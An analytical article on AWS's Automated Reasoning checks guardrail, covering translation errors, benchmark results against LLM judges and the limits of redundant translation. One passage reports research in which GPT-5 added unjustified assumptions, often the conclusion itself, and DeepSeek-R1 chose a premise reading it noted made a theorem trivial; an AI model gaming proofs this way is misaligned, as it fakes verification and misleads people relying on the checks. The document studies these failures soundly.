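Some translation errors are much more dangerous than others. One formula is stronger than another if it rules out more situations, so *days* = 12 is stronger than *days* ≤ 30. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) works out when a translated software requirement can safely be stronger or weaker than the original text. The formula must be no stronger if the system relies on it as an assumption, and no weaker if the system has to guarantee it.

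To approve an answer in ARc, the solver must prove the conclusion C from the rules M and the premises P. Suppose M and P are no stronger than the real policy and the facts stated in the text, and C is at least as strong as the chatbot's claim. Then every situation that fits the policy and the stated facts also satisfies M and P, so the proof guarantees that C, and with it the chatbot's claim, is true in all those situations. Unless the text contradicts itself or the policy, a false approval therefore requires a rule or premise that is too strong, or a conclusion that is too weak.

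Such errors occur even in carefully prepared material. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) re-examined a well-known set of mathematics problems written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Some of the formal statements were easier to prove than the originals because they included extra assumptions, left out part of the problem or simplified the goal. Extra assumptions correspond to a premise that is too strong, and a simplified goal corresponds to a conclusion that is too weak.

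#### A premise that the text did not state

The chatbot writes, "You bought the kettle 12 days ago, so you get a refund." The correct premise is *days* = 12, and the verdict should be Satisfiable. If the translating model assumes that a customer who asks for a refund has the receipt, it adds *receipt* to the premises. Rule 1 then requires a refund, and ARc returns Valid. The solver can't detect that the translating model filled in a missing fact, much as the models in *Know Your Limits* did.

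If the translation leaves out a word, a premise can also become too strong. In AWS's example, a student says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy model has a variable for a doctor's note but none for whether it is fake, the translation may include the note without "fake", and the verdict may be Valid. AWS expects ARc to list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it could not translate, so an application that reads this list can still block the answer.

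The most extreme added premise is the conclusion itself. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) observed this in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, where they had language models translate 303 logic problems in one step and prove the conclusions in another. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) added assumptions during the proof step in 107 of 909 attempts, usually after failing to find a proof without them. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed further, GPT-5 assumed what it was supposed to prove. ARc prevents this particular behaviour because it uses a solver for the proof step, and a solver cannot add assumptions.

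The other model in the experiment, DeepSeek-R1, is more relevant to ARc. It made its errors during translation and almost never changed the formulas during the proof step. In one case, its reasoning noted that a particular reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", and it then used that reading. The resulting formulas were consistent and the proof was correct. ARc's translators have less incentive to do this, since they aren't asked to prove anything. Kim and colleagues also found no systematic gaming when the models translated and proved in a single step.

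If ARc's translator put *refund* in both the premises and the conclusion, ARc would return Valid under any policy that allows a refund in that situation. ARc warns when a premise or conclusion is always true or always false regardless of the rules, but *refund* alone is neither, so this warning would not appear. The solver would need no rules for the proof, though, so an application could treat an empty list of supporting rules as a sign of trouble.

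#### A conclusion that is too weak

Suppose the chatbot writes, "You bought the kettle 12 days ago, so you get a refund with or without the receipt." The policy doesn't support this, because the manager decides when there is no receipt. If the translating model omits "or without", the conclusion becomes *receipt* → *refund*, which follows from rule 1, so ARc approves the answer. The policy model has variables for everything the sentence mentions, so there may be no untranslated text to reveal the mistake.

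The translated conclusion can also omit part of an answer because the policy model has no variable for it. For example, the shop's model has no variable for postage, and the answer is "You have the receipt and it's day 12, so you get a refund and we pay the return postage." ARc checks the refund, finds it Valid and reports the postage as an untranslated claim. It also adds a NoTranslations finding. AWS's sample code for combining the findings ranks NoTranslations as less severe than Valid, so the overall result is "valid". AWS tells developers to look at the untranslated claims separately, but a developer who copies the code and skips that advice will send the customer an unchecked promise about postage.

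#### A rule that is too strong

If the Policy Model Creator overlooks the words "and has the receipt" in the shop's first rule, the rule becomes *days* ≤ 30 → *refund*. AWS would call it too permissive because it gives refunds to more people. In logic, it is too strong because it rules out more situations: a customer who returns an item within 30 days can no longer be refused a refund, whether or not they have the receipt. The answer "You bought the kettle 12 days ago, so you get a refund" is then Valid, even if its translation is perfect.

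*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) uses criteria under which a translated rule fails if its condition excludes a case that the original sentence covers or if its conclusion asserts more than the sentence does. Counting both as failures makes sense for measuring faithfulness. In a guardrail, however, the first fault mostly causes approvals to be withheld, while the second can cause false approvals.

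Repairing a rule that is too strong takes some care, because adding a rule never withdraws a conclusion. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* discusses a policy model that grants parental leave to all full-time employees, although the document also requires more than 12 months of service:

*isFullTime* → *eligible*

One of the fixes AWS suggests is to add the missing restriction as a new rule:

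(*isFullTime* and *tenureMonths* ≤ 12) → not *eligible*

If the old rule stays in place, this solves only part of the problem. For a full-time employee with 3 months of service, the two rules conflict, so the verdict changes from a false Valid to Impossible. But if the chatbot writes only, "You work full-time, so you can take parental leave," the old rule still makes the verdict Valid. Together, the two rules imply that every full-time employee has more than 12 months of service, and the premises don't contradict that.

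AWS states that conflicting rules produce Impossible for all requests that involve them. Under the conditions in An and colleagues' paper, this is true only when the premises make the rules contradict each other. A vaguer text can be falsely approved under the same two rules. AWS also suggests editing the old rule to add the missing condition, which removes the false approval and makes the vague answer Satisfiable. If the new restriction is also in place, a claim that someone with 3 months of service is eligible becomes Invalid.

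#### Errors in the other direction

The opposite errors mostly lower recall. If the chatbot mentions the receipt and the translation leaves it out, a correct answer drops from Valid to Satisfiable. A conclusion that is too strong has the same effect. "You've lost the receipt, but you might get a refund" is correct, but if the translating model drops "might" and writes *refund*, the solver can't prove it. Rules can also be too weak, like AWS's parental leave rule that leaves out employees with exactly 12 months of service. *FormalRx* (2026), which classifies translation errors in mathematics, describes the same split between errors of meaning that make the intended proof trivial and those that make it impossible.

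Texts that contradict themselves are an exception, because an omission in the translation can cause a false approval. Suppose the chatbot writes, "You bought the kettle 12 days ago according to the order and 40 days ago according to the invoice, and you have the receipt, so you get a refund." If the translation includes both numbers as values of *days*, the verdict is Impossible. If it leaves out the 40 days, the premises are weaker and the verdict is Valid.

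Many mistakes are partly too strong and partly too weak, because they replace one fact with another. If the translating model turns "2 years" into *tenureMonths* = 2, it loses a fact that the text stated and adds one that it didn't. Under a policy model that grants leave after 12 months and refuses it before then, the guardrail marks "You've worked here for 2 years, so you can take leave" as Invalid and rejects a correct answer. It marks "You've only worked here for 2 years, so you can't take leave yet" as Valid, and an employee who is entitled to leave receives a refusal along with a proof that supports it.

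## How accurate is it compared with other checkers?

An and colleagues compared ARc with 13 other set-ups on the same questions. LINC, an academic system, was the only one that gave fewer false approvals than ARc, and also the only one that approved fewer correct answers.

### The ConditionalQA-logic test

The test questions come from *ConditionalQA* (2021), a public collection of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. About half are yes-or-no questions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) quotes a question about Lucy, an employee who has raised a grievance and asks who can accompany her to the meeting. The policy lets her bring a colleague or a trade union representative. She may also be able to bring a family member, depending on her employer's HR procedure.

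An and colleagues built ConditionalQA-logic from 391 questions about 59 documents, and produced most of the bad answers by altering good ones. The examples in the table show how each change would alter an answer about Lucy's family member.

| Correct verdict | How An and colleagues made the item | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Kept the original answer | "A family member can come if the HR procedure allows it." | 377 |
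| Invalid | Negated the claim | "A family member can't come if the HR procedure allows it." | 112 |
| Satisfiable | Removed a condition | "A family member can come." | 56 |
| Impossible | Merged contradictory conditions | "If the HR procedure allows it and also forbids it, a family member can come." | 4 |
| NoTranslations | Kept a question that the document does not answer | An answer about who pays the family member's train fare | 14 |

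That makes 563 items, 377 with valid answers and 186 with bad ones. The scoring treats all bad answers alike, so a checker only has to decide whether an answer is valid. An and colleagues ran every item three times because a language model's output can vary between runs. This gave 1,689 decisions, 1,131 on valid answers and 558 on bad ones.

ARc used unvetted policy models straight from the Policy Model Creator. This approach suits the documents, which An and colleagues describe in the November 2025 version of their paper as small and self-contained, unlike many real policies.

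### The other checkers

The LLM judges all received the same prompt, with an explanation of ARc's seven verdicts and instructions to pick one and to look for conditions, exceptions and edge cases that the answer fails to mention. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, was used as a single judge both with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Two further set-ups combined three judges. One approved an answer only if all three called it valid, and the other if at least two did.

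FACTS Grounding is a set of prompts for asking a language model whether a document supports an answer. An and colleagues ran three of these prompts on Sonnet 4.5. With one, the model judges the answer as a whole, with another it goes through the answer span by span, and with the third it returns the result in JSON, a structured data format.

Three more checkers look for hallucinations (plausible but false statements). MiniCheck is designed to check claims against a document with little computing power. RefChecker uses one model to extract the claims from an answer and another to check them. SelfCheckGPT has a model answer the question three more times and tests whether the original answer agrees with the new ones.

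The last three competitors use formal logic. An and colleagues paired Logic-LM, the puzzle-solving system from 2023, with Prover9, a program that searches for proofs. According to *LEANGUARD* (2026), Proof of Thought translates a model's structured output into first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there exists", and passes the result to a theorem prover. LINC also uses first-order logic and Prover9, and takes a vote over several translations.

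| Checker | Soundness | False-positive rate | Precision | Recall | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 10 |
| Three LLM judges, all agree | 98.2% | 5.4% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 30 |
| Three LLM judges, two agree | 97.9% | 6.3% | 92.1% | 36.3% | 35 |
| One LLM judge | 97.9% | 6.3% | 92.0% | 35.4% | 35 |
| One LLM judge, extended thinking | 97.1% | 8.8% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 49 |
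| FACTS Grounding, by span | 95.0% | 15.2% | 90.4% | 70.6% | 85 |
| FACTS Grounding, JSON | 94.6% | 16.5% | 89.7% | 70.5% | 92 |
| FACTS Grounding, whole response | 83.8% | 49.1% | 78.3% | 87.6% | 274 |
| MiniCheck | 88.5% | 34.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% | 195 |
| RefChecker | 91.9% | 24.6% | 86.3% | 76.0% | 137 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 21.1% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 118 |
| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 5.9% | 86.4% | 18.6% | 33 |
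| Proof of Thought | 88.8% | 33.9% | 81.2% | 72.2% | 189 |
| LINC | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 1 |

The 99% soundness target allows at most 16 false approvals in 1,689 decisions, and only ARc and LINC meet it. ARc approved 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, and LINC approved 75. The soundness scores make the weaker checkers look better than they are, because only a third of the answers were invalid and a checker that approved everything would still score 67%.

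Failed translations also raise the soundness scores, because the table counts each one as a refusal to approve. LINC failed to produce a usable translation in 696 decisions and Logic-LM in 1,149. Logic-LM gave a verdict in only 540 decisions, and 33 of those were false approvals, so its soundness was about 94% on the cases it could handle, compared with 98% when the failures are included. ARc failed this way only five times, which is an advantage over the older logic systems.

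How strict an LLM judge is depends heavily on its prompt, as the rows for Sonnet 4.5 show. With AWS's prompt, which includes instructions to look for missing conditions, the model approved 35.4% of the valid answers and 6.3% of the bad ones. With the FACTS prompt for whole responses, it approved 87.6% of the valid answers and 49.1% of the bad ones. An and colleagues did not look for a prompt that would bring an LLM judge up to 99% soundness.

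### ARc and a judge at equal recall

The judge with extended thinking approved 622 valid answers and 49 bad ones, while ARc approved 169 valid answers and 10 bad ones. The paper does not show how far ARc approved fewer bad answers simply because it approved fewer answers overall, but the counts in the table allow a rough estimate.

Suppose someone took the judge's approvals and threw most of them away at random, until only 169 of the 622 correct ones were left. The judge would then have the same recall as ARc. Random discarding removes right and wrong approvals in the same proportion, so the number of false approvals left would be about

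49 × 169/622 ≈ 13

If random discarding cut the judge's false approvals to 13 in 1,689 decisions, its soundness would be 99.2%, which would meet the target with no improvement in its judgment. Switching from this judge to ARc removes 39 false approvals, but random discarding alone would remove about 36. The remaining difference, 13 false approvals against ARc's 10, is small enough to be chance.

The same calculation leaves the other three judge set-ups with 14 or 15 false approvals, so they would meet the target too. FACTS Grounding by span would miss it with 18, as would SelfCheckGPT with 20, Logic-LM with 27 and Proof of Thought with 39. ARc does seem better than these four at picking out valid answers, though the gap is smaller than in the soundness column. LINC has a lower recall than ARc, so in this comparison ARc has to discard approvals instead. If it did so at random until it had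 as many correct approvals as LINC, 75, about four false approvals would remain, compared with LINC's one.

A guardrail can discard doubtful approvals, such as those on which several judges disagree, but here this worked only slightly better than discarding approvals at random. Requiring three plain judges to agree, instead of relying on one, cut correct approvals from 400 to 366 and false ones from 35 to 30. Discarding the same share of approvals at random would have left 32 false ones. An and colleagues report no such vote for the judge with extended thinking, which was the most precise and so the most interesting one to try it on.

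### Soundness or precision

Despite its soundness of 99.4%, 10 of ARc's 179 approvals on this test were wrong, or about one in 18.

An and colleagues chose soundness over precision because their customers worry about wrong approvals across all requests. They also regard a withheld approval as a delay rather than a failure, since the chatbot can revise the answer or pass the customer to staff. Wrongly approving an answer such as "you qualify at 0% interest" does immediate harm.

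An operator can use a guardrail's soundness and its volume of traffic to estimate the risk of a false approval. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told customers in December 2026 that a 0.1% error rate per step leaves an AI agent only about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps. (The figure is 37% if the errors are independent.) By the same arithmetic, a guardrail with ARc's rate of false approvals on this test would have a 55% chance of checking 100 answers without a false approval.

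A customer who has just received an approved answer, by contrast, wants to know whether it is right, and only precision measures how likely that is. Precision depends heavily on how often the chatbot is right. An and colleagues set the share of valid answers in ConditionalQA-logic at 67% when they built the dataset. The next table varies that share while keeping each checker's recall and false-positive rate as measured. The paper gives only the figures for 67%; the rest are calculated from those rates.

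| Share of answers that are valid | ARc: soundness | ARc: precision | Judge with extended thinking: soundness | Judge with extended thinking: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 99% | 99.6% | 99% |
| 67% | 99.4% | 94% | 97.1% | 93% |
| 50% | 99.1% | 89% | 95.6% | 86% |
| 20% | 98.6% | 68% | 93.0% | 61% |

About 99% of ARc's approvals are right if 95% of a chatbot's answers are valid, but only about 68% are right if 20% of the answers are valid. A low share of valid answers is plausible for a guardrail that handles mostly difficult questions, or answers that somebody is trying to manipulate.

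The top row also weakens the case for ARc because the plain judge meets the 99% target there too. A checker meets the target if its false-positive rate times the share of bad answers is at most 1%. This judge does so when up to 11% of the answers are bad, and ARc does so when up to 56% are. ARc's extra strictness is therefore most useful when the chatbot is unreliable.

Consider 1,000 answers from the good chatbot, 950 of them valid. ARc would approve about 142 valid answers and one bad one. The judge would approve about 522 valid answers and four bad ones. Choosing ARc would prevent three or four false approvals and hold back 380 more correct answers, which is roughly 110 for each mistake prevented. A lender might accept that price and a shop that refunds kettles might not. (The calculation assumes that the chatbot's bad answers are as hard to spot as those in the test.)

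### A judge that reads the extracted rules

An and colleagues also tried the extracted rules without the solver, giving them to three LLM judges either in place of the document or alongside it.

This experiment used the earlier version of the test, which had 522 items and 1,566 decisions, so the fair comparison is with ARc's results on that version.

| Checker | Soundness | Precision | Recall | False approvals |
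|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges with the document | 98.3% | 92.1% | 29.0% | 26 |
| Three judges with the rules | 98.9% | 93.5% | 24.7% | 18 |
| Three judges with both | 97.6% | 90.6% | 34.2% | 37 |
| ARc | 99.2% | 92.6% | 15.6% | 13 |

Giving the judges the rules instead of the document raised soundness from 98.3% to 98.9%. Only part of that gain came from approving less often. If approvals had been discarded at random until recall fell to the same level, 22 false approvals would have remained, but the judges gave 18. Similarly, models in the legal reasoning experiment in *Know Your Limits* made fewer unsupported leaps when they worked from formulas.

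The judges approved more answers of both kinds when they were given both texts. An and colleagues do not explain why, but the document may let a judge fill gaps in the rules.

If the language model judges that were given the rules had their approvals randomly discarded until their recall matched ARc's, they would have given about 11 false approvals, compared with ARc's 13. The difference is too small to show that the judges did better, but there is no sign that ARc's solver made approvals more reliable than those of a language model reading the same rules.

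One plausible reason is that the judge skips the error-prone step of translating the answer into logic but has to do the reasoning itself. On short documents the reasoning is easy, so these two effects roughly cancel out. The solver should do better on a policy with interacting discounts and fees, like that of the invented park, but ConditionalQA-logic was not designed to measure this. The judge also gives no proof that anyone could check afterwards.

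### Weak points of the test

An and colleagues acknowledge that their bad answers are artificial. Deleting a condition or turning a "yes" into a "no" may not resemble the mistakes that chatbots make. A real chatbot might get every condition right but apply the wrong deadline, or combine two rules that don't belong together. The published results also don't break down the false approvals by type of mistake, so someone who knows that a chatbot mostly leaves out conditions can't work out how often ARc would wrongly approve those answers.

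The 1,689 decisions are not independent, because each item appears three times and the altered answers share their questions and documents with the originals. If the same mistakes recurred in every run, ARc's ten false approvals could come from as few as four items, and the unanimous judges' 30 from as few as ten. If all the decisions were independent, ten false approvals would be consistent with a true soundness of about 98.9% to 99.7%, a range that extends slightly below the target. The actual uncertainty is larger, both for ARc's soundness and for its lead over the judges.

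Some of the labels may also be wrong. Xiao and Cai audited nine public benchmarks of policy decisions, including the part of ConditionalQA that An and colleagues used to build their test. One question in that part asks who can accompany Lucy *other than* a colleague or a union representative, if HR allows it. The stored answer still lists the colleague and the union representative. It also lists an adviser from Citizens Advice, a British advice charity, but only if HR gives permission, which is already a given in the question.

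An item like that can distort the scores in both directions. A checker that correctly rejects the stored answer loses recall. If someone removes the superfluous condition to produce a "Satisfiable" item, the claim about the adviser still follows from the policy and the question, so a checker that correctly approves it could be marked as making a false approval. A handful of such labels would matter when the total is ten. Xiao and Cai examined selected cases and give no overall error rate. They also concluded that one suspected error in ConditionalQA was a false alarm.

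They could find these faults because the benchmarks are public. In another benchmark, on US tax law, the scoring program deleted decimal points and read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Correcting the scorer raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. An and colleagues have not released ConditionalQA-logic, so outsiders can't look for similar faults in it or run a new judge on it. All the figures in the comparison come from AWS, including those for its competitors.

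The results may not carry over to longer documents either. On the Ryanair policy, ARc without vetting approved 2 of 18 bad items, or 11%, compared with 1.8% here. Eighteen items is a very small sample, but one would expect a higher rate for a document whose exceptions appear far from the rules.

### Newer judges and outside trials

The comparison also goes out of date quickly. Between the two versions of the paper, An and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the main judge. With extended thinking, the judge's false-positive rate fell from 15.4% to 8.8%, while its recall barely changed. ARc's false-positive rate fell from 2.5% to 1.8%. At equal recall, the earlier judge would have given about 22 false approvals to ARc's 13, and the later judge 13 to ARc's 10. The new model removed most of ARc's lead, although the test set also grew by 41 items between versions. AWS has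 published no comparison with the much stronger models released since, which might also improve ARc's translations.

A newer model can be a less strict judge. With the FACTS prompt for whole responses, the same change of model raised the false-positive rate from 17.0% to 49.1%. A company that relies on an LLM judge therefore needs to retest it whenever the model changes.

*SafePyramid* (2026) tested more recent models on the related task of applying a policy given in the prompt. On the strictest version of one of its scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 54.0% at the easiest of three levels to 12.9% at the hardest, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 58.1% to 13.7%. These scores can't be compared with ARc's rates of false approval, which measure something different, but they suggest that judges from 2026 still have trouble with complicated policies.

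There is little independent evidence on ARc. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) warns that many valid answers may wait for human review, but it relies on AWS's benchmark. The consultancy tecRacer tried the product in *The cure?* (2025), using an invented company that insures households against vampires, zombies and aliens, with cover for at most 50 zombies per incident. When a customer had 51, the chatbot correctly replied that the basic policy didn't cover them. ARc returned Valid in one run and TranslationAmbiguous in another.

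tecRacer attributes the difference to the randomness of language models. The printed logs show a second possible cause, because the question has "plans to hold" in one run and "plans to held" in the other. Either way, a correct answer lost its approval for a reason that had nothing to do with the policy. In the printed results, ARc approved no wrong answer, but the trial covered only a handful of questions.

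### "Up to 99% accuracy"

AWS's marketing gives a different impression from its research. According to VentureBeat, the company said at the December 2024 preview that the product could catch nearly 100% of all hallucinations. The August 2025 launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), doesn't define the 99% figure, and neither does the product announcement from the same month. In June 2026, after the research was published, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still advertised "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses".

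On ConditionalQA-logic, ARc recognized 15 out of 100 correct responses, not the 99 that a reader might naturally assume. It classified 42.4% of all responses correctly, the second-lowest accuracy in the comparison. SelfCheckGPT had the highest, at 83.8%, and a checker that approved every answer would have scored 67%. Vetting helps, but the vetted model of the Ryanair policy still reached only 61.3%.

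The claim about hallucinations is better supported. ARc withheld approval from 548 of the 558 bad answers (98.2%), but also from 85% of the good ones, so a customer can conclude very little when ARc doesn't approve an answer.

Byron Cook, a vice president in AWS's automated reasoning group, told VentureBeat that the tool performed about as well as people with the rule book in front of them. He based this on data that some customers had let AWS review, along with documents that marked answers as right or wrong. Such a comparison would involve real questions and real mistakes, which ConditionalQA-logic lacks, but Cook gave no figures.

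## How much does translating several times help?

On ConditionalQA-logic, ARc met its 99% soundness target only when it translated each answer more than once and compared the results. Requiring three translations to agree cut false approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Most of the gain in soundness came from approving fewer answers.

### How ARc measures agreement

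An and colleagues set out the procedure, redundant translation, in five lines of pseudocode:

1. Take the text, the policy model and a list of *k* language models (three in their tests).
2. Start with an empty list of findings, and have each model translate the text. This gives *k* translations, each of them a list of premise-conclusion pairs.
3. Go through every pair in every translation.
4. Count how many of the *k* translations support the pair, divide by *k*, and store the pair with the result as its confidence score.
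5. Return all the pairs with their scores.

The fourth line does the real work. A translation T supports a pair with premise P and conclusion C if it meets two conditions:

T ⊨ (P → C) and T ⊭ ¬P

The first condition is that T entails "if P, then C". An and colleagues do not state how a list of pairs becomes a formula, so the examples here assume that a translation asserts "if P, then C" for each of its pairs. The second is that T does not rule out P. Suppose a translation contains both *days* = 12 → *refund* and *days* = 12 → not *refund*. Together these imply that *days* is not 12, so they entail every claim about day 12. Without the second condition, the translation would support all of those claims.

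This count compares the translations with each other and doesn't use the policy model's rules. If a pair's score reaches the agreement threshold, the solver then checks the pair against the rules. Otherwise the verdict is TranslationAmbiguous.

In the example of the senior at the park gate, all three models produced the same premises and the conclusion *not isEntryAllowed*, so the pair scored 3/3. If one model had written *isEntryAllowed* instead, ARc would have returned two pairs, the original with a score of 2/3 and the alternative with 1/3. At the default threshold of 3/3, neither would have received a logical verdict.

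A disagreement about the premises works differently. For example, the answer "You bought the kettle 12 days ago, so you get a refund" should come out as Satisfiable because it doesn't mention the receipt. Translators A and B translate it correctly, but translator C adds a receipt to the premises.

| Pair | A supports it | B supports it | C supports it | Score | Verdict under the shop's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
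| *days* = 12 → *refund* (from A and B) | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 | Satisfiable |
| (*days* = 12 and *receipt*) → *refund* (from C) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/3 | Valid |

The pair with the invented receipt gets the higher score, although only one model produced it. If 12 days are enough for a refund, then 12 days and a receipt are enough too. A and B therefore both entail C's weaker claim, but C doesn't entail theirs.

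An application that follows AWS's advice and uses the worst verdict still won't approve the wrong answer. At a threshold of 3/3, the pair from A and B becomes TranslationAmbiguous, which ranks as worse than C's Valid. At 2/3 it becomes Satisfiable, which also blocks approval. But an application that looked only for a Valid finding with full confidence would send the customer the wrong answer.

If every pair from every translation scores 3/3, each translation entails all the others, so they are logically equivalent. The protection depends on the whole set of scores, because a perfect score for a single pair proves much less.

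### Comparing formulas, strings and outcomes

Checking whether the text of two translations matches takes less computation than using a solver, but it counts the same condition written in different ways as a disagreement. For example, "*days* ≤ 30 and *receipt*" means the same as "*receipt* and not (*days* > 30)". Similarly, *days* ≤ 30 means the same as *days* < 31, but only if *days* must be a whole number. A looser measure of text similarity could treat *days* ≤ 30 and *days* ≥ 30 as agreeing, because they differ by one character. A solver avoids both errors by searching for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false.

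*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compares the outcomes of ten translations from one model. The system runs the theorem prover Prover9 on each translation and returns the most common result out of true, false and uncertain. If there is a tie, it returns the tied result that came up first.

Translations can reach the same outcome for different reasons. Suppose one translator of the kettle answer adds *receipt*, another adds *agrees* (the manager agrees to a refund), and a third adds nothing. Under the shop's rules, either invented fact is enough for a refund on day 12. A vote over outcomes gives two votes for Valid and one for Satisfiable, so the wrong answer passes. In ARc, the two pairs with invented facts score 2/3 each, since the plain translation supports both, and the plain pair scores 1/3. At a threshold of 3/3, no pair gets a verdict.

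LINC could not easily have compared its formulas, because the model creates new predicates for each translation. In one example from Olausson and colleagues, the model combined three facts about a man into a single predicate, *NaziGermanPolitician*, so the prover could not infer that he was German. Another translation might have used three separate predicates, and a solver cannot determine that the two vocabularies are related. ARc's translators all use the policy model's variables, so their formulas can be compared directly.

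Drawing ten translations to vote over also made it more likely that LINC would get some that ran. The translations contained syntax errors 13% of the time with GPT-4 and 38% of the time with StarCoder+, a much smaller model. The weaker models gained most from the extra samples. LINC gave only one false approval on ConditionalQA-logic, but that is weak evidence about whether voting over outcomes is safe, because LINC so often failed to produce a usable translation there.

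The system in *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ARc, and several of the same researchers worked on both. VERGE splits a model's answer into individual claims and sorts them by type. For each logical or mathematical claim, it generates three candidate formulas. The solver Z3 then checks each pair for equivalence by searching for a situation in which the two formulas differ, with a limit of two seconds per pair. VERGE accepts a formula if at least two of the three candidates are equivalent. It also translates the formula back into English and compares the result with the original claim.

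VERGE's test is stricter than ARc's because two formulas must entail each other to count as agreeing, so a translation that added a receipt would always count as a disagreement. It is looser because only two of the three candidates have to agree. Singh and colleagues call the method "multi-model consensus", but they draw all three candidates from the same model.

The systems also respond differently when the candidates disagree. ARc declines to give a logical verdict. VERGE asks the model for a corrected formula that is at least as strong as the old one or, according to an appendix, hands the claim to a panel of LLM judges. A claim that the judges support earns 0.9 points, and a proven claim earns 1.0. VERGE accepts an answer with an overall score of 0.75 if its claims are consistent with each other, so it can accept an answer without having proved any of it. That may suit a system for solving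 puzzles, but a company that bought a guardrail to get proofs would need to know whether an answer was proved or only supported by the judges.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of removing the solver, the sorting of claims or the detailed feedback. They did not remove the consensus step by itself, so their results don't show how much it contributes.

### What agreement achieved in ARc

An and colleagues did run that experiment, using the same 1,689 decisions as in their comparison with other checkers.

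| Setting | Correct approvals (of 1,131) | False approvals (of 558) | Soundness | False-positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 4.8% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three translations, threshold 2/3 | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 2.5% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| Three translations, threshold 3/3 | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 14.9% |

Random discarding, the yardstick applied to the LLM judges, shows how much of this improvement came from approving less. Cutting the single-translation approvals to 169 correct ones would have left this many false approvals:

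27 × 169/317 ≈ 14

ARc had 10 false approvals, so agreement picked out correct approvals better than chance. But discarding approvals at random would have removed about 13 false approvals instead of 17, and it would also have met the 99% target, with a soundness of 99.1%.

Going from one translation to 3/3 cut correct approvals by 47% and false approvals by 63%. A good filter would show a much wider gap. The share of approvals that were wrong fell from 7.8% to 5.6%, but there were so few false approvals that this difference could easily be chance.

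In ARc, the 2/3 setting cut correct approvals from 317 to 191, nearly as much as unanimity did. This looks odd at first, because a majority vote normally approves about as often as a single voter does. Among the LLM judges, for example, one judge gave 400 correct approvals and a two-thirds majority gave 410.

This is probably because ARc applies the threshold to each pair and keeps the pairs that fall short. In the park example, when one model disagrees with the others, the majority's pair passes at 2/3, but the other pair becomes TranslationAmbiguous. If the final result is the worst verdict among the pairs, one disagreeing model can still block the answer. An and colleagues don't explain how they combined the pairs in this experiment, but this explanation would fit their numbers.

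Disagreement between translations is also not the main reason for ARc's low recall. With only one translation, ARc failed to approve 814 of the 1,131 valid answers. Requiring three translations to agree added 148 more.

### Why three translations fail together

If the three translations made their mistakes independently, agreement would be a much better filter. Each translation leads to a false approval for 4.8% of bad answers, so all three would do so for about

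0.048 × 0.048 × 0.048 ≈ 0.01%

That comes to 0.06 false approvals in 558 decisions. ARc had 10, or 1.8%, which is about 160 times as many.

This can happen just because some texts are harder than others, even if the translators don't influence each other. Suppose 8% of the bad answers are tricky, and each translation independently leads to a false approval for 61% of those and none of the rest. One translation then gives a false-positive rate of 4.9%, and three that must agree give 1.8%, close to ARc's rates. An answer containing "last month" might be tricky, because several models could all translate the phrase as *days* ≤ 30.

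#### Lessons from redundant programs

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and a vote over the programs' outputs is supposed to mask each team's mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such mistakes are independent. They had 27 students at two universities, working separately, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes these shared failures to shared readings of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar habits of reasoning.

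In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages and kept the 48 programs that passed an initial test. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same two conditions, which required checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake turned up in all three languages and with agents from different companies.

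Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which was easy to outvote. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members failed on the same inputs. By analogy, ARc's comparison should usually catch a mistake that only one translator makes, but often miss a misreading they are all prone to.

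#### Shared mistakes between language models

Language models tend to share their misreadings. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better translators should make fewer mistakes, but they may share a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain.

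The pattern also appears in legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

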